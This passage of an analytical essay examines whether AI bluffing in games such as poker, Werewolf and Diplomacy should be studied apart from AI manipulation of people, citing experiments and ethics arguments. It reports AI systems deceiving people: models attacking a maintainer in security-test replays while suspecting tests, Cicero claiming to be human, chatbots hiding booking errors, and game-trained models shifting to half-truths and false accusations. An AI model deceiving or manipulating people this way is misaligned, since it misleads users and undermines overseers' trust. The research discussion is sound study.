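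Another possibility is that the model could draw the right conclusion when asked, but seldom raised the question while working on the task. In many of the replays in which models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. The replays can't fully separate these explanations, because the only evidence about the model's reasoning is what it wrote. They also measured whether the attack continued, not how much the model deceived the maintainer.

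Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models almost never did. But they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models were safer or had recognised the test.

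## Arguments for and against a separate field of research

One argument for treating bluffing in games and the manipulation of people as separate subjects is that players accept bluffing as part of the game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a language model trained to play Werewolf, calls bluffing in such games "fundamentally different from real-world deception" for this reason. A similar intuition applies to the security test, in which Mythos 5 described the maintainer it was attacking as a character in an exercise. Few people would have minded if that had been true.

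Four claims could justify separate fields. First, players know a game's rules and agree to them. Second, an equilibrium bluff works on anyone, while manipulation depends on some human weakness. Third, a game's winnings and losses stay inside the game. Fourth, research on manipulation needs data about people, ethics approval and a way to measure harm, which a game score doesn't provide. The table compares the main cases on the points relevant to these claims.

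| Case | Target | What earns reward | Knowledge of the target | Did the target agree to be misled? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, Pluribus | Professional players | Chips | Almost none | Yes | Chips won |
| Patrick | Casual online players | Chips | Each player's habits | By other players, but nobody mentioned a program | Money won |
| Path planners | Mostly programs, some volunteers | Often an observer's wrong guess | An assumed rule for how observers guess | Volunteers agreed to a study | Wrong guesses |
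| Adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues | Volunteers | A chosen action or payout | Records of people's choices | They agreed to a study | Choices, errors, earnings |
| Recommender systems | Simulated and real users | Clicks and viewing time | Viewing history | No | Engagement, changed tastes or opinions |
| Booking and therapy chatbots | Simulated users | Ratings | Messages and notes | No | Harmful replies |
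| Models trained on approval | Paid evaluators | Predicted approval or easy tests | Past judgements | No, though their job was to find errors | Wrong answers accepted |
| Chatbots told to persuade | Volunteers | Usually nothing, as few learned | Usually little | They agreed to a study | Changed beliefs and choices |
| Cicero | Diplomacy players | Points | Records of human games | By other players, but nobody mentioned a program | Score, broken promises |

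Libratus fits the four claims fairly well, but other game-playing programs don't. Patrick followed the rules of poker and still relied on its opponents' mistakes.

### Consent and the risk of being bluffed

Philosophers were arguing about whether the rules of poker excuse deception elsewhere long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1968 the *Harvard Business Review* published Albert Carr's article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker. Poker calls for "cunning deception and concealment of one's strength and intentions", Carr wrote in a passage quoted by Lee, in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, and nobody thinks any worse of the game for that. He believed that business was also a game with its own ethics. These ethics allow people to tell less than the whole truth, according to the summary by Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique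 of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*

A university outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's factual claim that many or most business people accept bluffing from his moral claim that it is legitimate. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because sellers may all accept bluffing among themselves while a buyer has never heard of the custom. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by arguing that flattery is legitimate because everyone in the industry knows chatbots flatter people.

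Carr's critics have attacked the idea that people consent to being lied to. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, discusses Charles Sherwood's objection that people can always make unspoken consent explicit without changing the deal. A diner who orders from a menu silently agrees to pay, and signing a form saying so would be odd but harmless. But if negotiators explicitly agreed to be lied to, their words would lose most of their meaning. Some followers of Kant argue that people can't properly consent even to a single lie, because they would have to know that the statement was a lie, and then they wouldn't believe it.

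Strudler replies that people can agree to hear a lie without knowing which statement it will be. If a friend asks permission to tell one lie in the next five minutes, the listener can say yes and still be fooled. The party game Liar, Liar works this way, since players earn points by telling each other false stories about their lives.

An equilibrium bluff in poker has the same structure. In Kuhn poker, a player holding a queen can know that one bet in four comes from a jack and still be unable to profit from it. Sherwood's test is therefore useful for comparing programs, whatever its merits as a general theory of consent. Libratus would pass it, while the booking chatbot, and to some extent Patrick, depended on people not knowing how the program behaved.

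Strudler doesn't think people generally consent to lies in business, because consenting to an activity doesn't mean consenting to everything unpleasant about it. Someone who accepts a lift from a driver who sometimes drinks has not agreed to be driven by a drunk. He proposes a different standard, *assumption of risk*, which people meet if they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to a risk and it is fair to impose it on them. His example is Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to any deception. The others may bluff him anyway, because he knows they will and it would be unfair to make them change their game for him.

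Unlike Paolo, a novice who doesn't know that poker players bluff hasn't knowingly taken the risk. By this standard, a bluff may wrong the novice even though Libratus would make the same bet against a professional. Whether a bluff wrongs someone therefore depends on what the player knows as well as on the rules of the game. This is easy to fix in poker, because somebody can explain bluffing to the novice before the first hand and the bluffs will still work.

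A notice that the booking chatbot sometimes lies about bookings would warn customers of the risk, but the risk would still be unfair, because a booking service is supposed to report bookings honestly. Patrick falls between these cases, because its opponents may not have known they could face a program. Researchers who test hidden-goal chatbots usually rely on participants' consent to take part, which covers less than consent to the particular influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't consent to an influence they don't know about.

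### Whether a bluff is a lie

A bluff could be acceptable because the other player has accepted the risk, or because it isn't a lie. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (Carson, 1993) considers the second reason, using the example of a seller who would accept $80,000 for a house but tells a buyer that $90,000 is the absolute minimum. Carson argues that this typically isn't a lie, although standard definitions count it as one because the seller makes a false statement in order to deceive. He defines lying as saying something false while warranting that it is true, which roughly means inviting the listener to rely on it. Experienced negotiators don't offer or expect such a guarantee about their lowest price.

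This makes lying depend on what the listener can reasonably expect, so the same sentence might be a lie to a first-time buyer and a bluff to an estate agent. One objection is that the seller names $90,000 hoping the buyer will give the figure some weight, and there seems to be little reason to do so if the statement carries no guarantee at all. Carson can answer that the seller may be deceiving the buyer without lying. According to *Lying and Deception*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines lying and deception separately and also distinguishes withholding information, half-truths and "spin".

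A bet in poker makes no statement, so it isn't a lie on either definition. This is one reason poker is a poor guide to systems that use language. A promise in Diplomacy is a statement, and players rely on promises, so on Carson's account a broken one could be a lie even though the rules permit it. It could still resemble an equilibrium bluff, because a player who admitted to breaking one promise in twenty might still find allies if nobody knew which promise it would be.

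Cicero's claim that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend is harder to excuse. Diplomacy players accept the risk that others will lie about their armies, but they may not have accepted that an opponent could lie about being human, and the rules of the game don't provide for such a lie.

### Strategies fitted to a weakness

The claim that bluffing needs no model of human weakness holds for equilibrium play but not for exploitative poker, and a recent experiment suggests that it also doesn't hold for much of what language models learn in games.

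*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three games in which some players hide their role or what they know. The model first imitated the winning side in 292 games between other models. It then played against Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, and improved through reinforcement learning, with wins and losses as the only feedback.

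The table shows how often the model won in the three training games and in three new ones, after 180 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Honest side, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
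| Honest side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players, both against Gemma, its training opponent, and against an opponent it hadn't trained with. It also made the model much better at hiding from Gemma but no better at hiding from the new opponent, which led He and colleagues to suggest that the deception had adapted to Gemma. In one game, the player who didn't know the secret word repeated an honest player's clue, "wool", and then copied an accusation against an innocent player almost word for word. The group voted out the innocent player. Such copying may work on Gemma and fail on an opponent that checks for it, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

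This is exploitative play, learned by a system with no data on its opponent except the games they played. Systems can also learn to exploit people this way, as in the two-button task. But influencing people doesn't always require a detailed model of their weaknesses. In the political persuasion experiments, a general instruction to supply plenty of facts had more effect than information about the individual. Whether a strategy is fitted to its target is a useful distinction, but both kinds of strategy occur in games and outside them.

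### Payoffs that leave the game

The trust game has rules, turns and scores, and the rules allow the program to keep everything it receives. But the score was money, so the investor's loss was real even though it happened in a game. The loss was small because the researchers kept the stakes low.

Poker for money raises the same problem. At the lowest stakes, Patrick won only about $48 after fees and rebates. With blinds a thousand times higher, the same winning rate would have brought in about $48,000, mostly from people who didn't know that a program was exploiting their mistakes, though players at those stakes would presumably have been harder to beat. The harm depends on the stakes, but a field defined by games would include both the low-stakes and high-stakes versions.

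A system may also use what it learns in a game elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that the outcome of a game resets, but methods for producing deceptive language can carry over to other settings. A poker program's blueprint is a set of probabilities for betting and folding, so it is useless for anything but poker. A language model that has learned to divert suspicion in Werewolf can also answer customers' questions, and it might use the same methods on them.

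In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), each model keeps a plain-English file of lessons from its own games. One role, the Jester, earns points by deceiving the other players. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote down increasingly elaborate strategies for deception. *Triadic Werewolf* warns that people could use the same process to develop deceptive instructions for use outside games. Someone could paste such a file into another model's prompt without retraining the model.

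### What research on people requires

Research on people needs safeguards that self-play doesn't. Researchers can have a poker program play itself billions of times without asking anyone's permission, but Dezfouli and colleagues needed new volunteers to test each adversary. The researchers whose chatbots promoted conspiracy theories had to correct the false beliefs they had caused, and counting wins could not have shown whether the corrections worked.

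But these needs depend on whether a study involves people, and many studies of games do. Patrick and Cicero both played members of the public, while the study of therapy and booking chatbots used only simulated users. Ethics rules that applied to "manipulation research" but exempted "game research" would cover the study with simulated users but not the two programs that misled real people.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* instead classifies research on deception by its risk. That approach seems better because it can distinguish a poker program that plays against itself from one that plays strangers for money. Research with human subjects still needs its own standards, but those standards don't require a separate theory of how systems learn to deceive.

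### Bluffs as evidence of an ability to deceive

The main surveys of the subject already cover games and manipulation together. Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* lists Pluribus's bluffs and AlphaStar's feints alongside sycophantic chatbots and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. It argues that risk assessments should consider whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. It recommends that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception, including single-purpose systems, as at least "high risk". Taken literally, this would mean that a poker program used only in a laboratory had to meet special requirements for documentation, human oversight and security.

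The later survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, also called *AI Deception*, defines bluffing as exaggerating one's capabilities, such as one's knowledge or confidence, and gives poker as an example. But a program that bets on a weak hand makes no claim about its abilities, and no user will trust it with a task because of the bet. Users may trust a chatbot that overstates its medical knowledge. Grouping the two together makes twenty years of poker research look like evidence about the chatbot.

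The surveys are right to treat bluffs as evidence, because bluffs show that training finds misleading moves when they earn more reward, even without any instruction to mislead. This supports the concern about chatbots trained on ratings, whether or not the poker players consented. Začiragić and colleagues contrast their programs' bluffing, a by-product of optimal play, with psychological manipulation. But manipulation can also be a by-product of optimisation, as it was when the booking chatbot learned to hide errors.

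The training methods overlap too. *Multi-agent KTO* uses a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization adapted to Werewolf. Williams and colleagues used the same basic method to train their chatbots on simulated ratings.

Rewards for influence are also similar in games and in political persuasion. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded models only for winning games such as Werewolf and Avalon. Learning was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 and then fell back to about 0.38. The models learned to influence others more reliably when the reward measured a specific effect, such as moving other players' votes towards a chosen target. Human observers also rated the trained models' behaviour as more persuasive. This kind of reward closely resembles the one in the political persuasion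 study, where a reward model predicted how far each reply would change someone's opinion.

He and colleagues, by contrast, got large improvements from rewarding only wins. Their model had first imitated successful players, which may have given it enough skill to learn from such a crude signal. Researchers who study manipulative chatbots would benefit from knowing why the two results differ, but strictly separating the fields would make them less likely to find out.

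### Does training in games make models less honest elsewhere?

Separate fields would make more sense if a model that learned to lie in Werewolf lied only in Werewolf, but some skills do carry over from games. *SPIRAL* (2025) found that models got better at reasoning tests, including mathematics, after playing tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Some skills carried over more than others. Models worked through problems case by case about as often in mathematics (71%) as in the games (72%), but they calculated expected values, the skill behind a good bluff, much less often in mathematics (28%) than in the games (78%).

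He and colleagues directly tested their model's honesty in 290 conversations in which it played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. GPT-6-Luna, a larger model, played the human and judged the answers. Answers that concealed the problem or were evasive about it counted as partial lies.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
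|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The games halved the model's rate of outright falsehoods. They made truthful answers slightly more common at first, but reinforcement learning then made no significant difference, as partial lies replaced outright ones. The model's play changed similarly. Between the end of imitation and step 240, hidden players stated fewer facts they knew to be false (down from 13% of speeches to 7%) but more often accused people they knew to be innocent (up from 22% to 40%). Unfair suspicions are harder to refute than false statements, which other players can check against the record of the game.

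The shift towards evasion is worrying because a customer may find a half-truth harder to catch than a lie. But the experiment can't show that practice at deceiving caused the shift. The model had practised honest roles as well as hidden ones, and the imitation stage also taught it the style of stronger models, which roughly halved the length of its replies. A better test would be to train one copy only in honest roles and another only in hidden ones, then compare their answers in the same conversations. Each copy would need several training runs, since the model's results on new games varied considerably from run to run.

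Other experiments are less direct. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained language models to bargain and rewarded them only for the payoff, not for deception. Agents with private information still became less honest in all four price ranges. The setting resembles Carson's example of the house, but the experiment shows how training changes a seller, not whether the seller's bluff is a lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimised only to win competitive bids drifted towards deception, and that deceptive strategies transferred between scenarios better than honest ones, which needed more adapting to each case. Both studies cover only competitive settings, so neither shows that these agents would also be dishonest as advisers.

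*Four Bridges* (2026) offers evidence for the opposite view. In a game designed to elicit deception, the leading models acted deceptively 73% of the time on average, with a range from 6% to 100%, without being instructed to deceive. The paper suggests that this behaviour comes from dispositions acquired in training, which would appear wherever similar incentives arise, but a high average in such a game can't establish this. The researchers also tried a method for steering models towards honesty that others had developed on tests where models report on themselves. The more strongly they applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, the less the model deceived in the game. If the same intervention works in both settings, the two kinds of dishonesty probably have something in common.

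Narrow training can affect honesty in unrelated areas. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models trained on badly wrong medical advice had an overall deception rate of 34.5% on a separate test, compared with 22.2% for models trained on ordinary medical data. None of that training involved a game, so the result does not show that training on games has the same effect.

The rules of a game might limit how far deception learned in it spreads to other situations. Researchers at Anthropic describe a technique called inoculation prompting, in which training instructions explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour. This can stop the model from showing the behaviour in other situations, perhaps because it learns to connect the behaviour with the request. Instructions for playing Werewolf similarly make clear that deception is part of the role, whereas nothing in a chatbot's training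 on user ratings makes deception part of its role. If the same mechanism applies, players' agreement to be bluffed would matter for training as well as for ethics. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same game and telling only one of them that the rules permit deception.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same test to manipulation and deception whether or not they occur in a game. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

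The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective, so it could apply to systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone asking them to. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A chatbot that openly argues for a housing policy with accurate facts is therefore unlikely to fall under it, however persuasive it is.

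The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that most people would call deceptive. Patrick's opponents lost pennies, and a false restaurant booking usually wastes someone's evening. A therapy chatbot that encouraged a real user to relapse would be much more likely to meet the requirement. A poker program might also cause significant financial harm if the stakes were high enough. A court would then have to decide whether bluffing or exploiting a player's habits impairs an informed decision when the player knows the rules. It would probably also have to consider Strudler's question about which risks the player has knowingly taken.

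The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It therefore gives little guidance on most of the experiments in the table, and research ethics committees have to decide what researchers may do to their volunteers.
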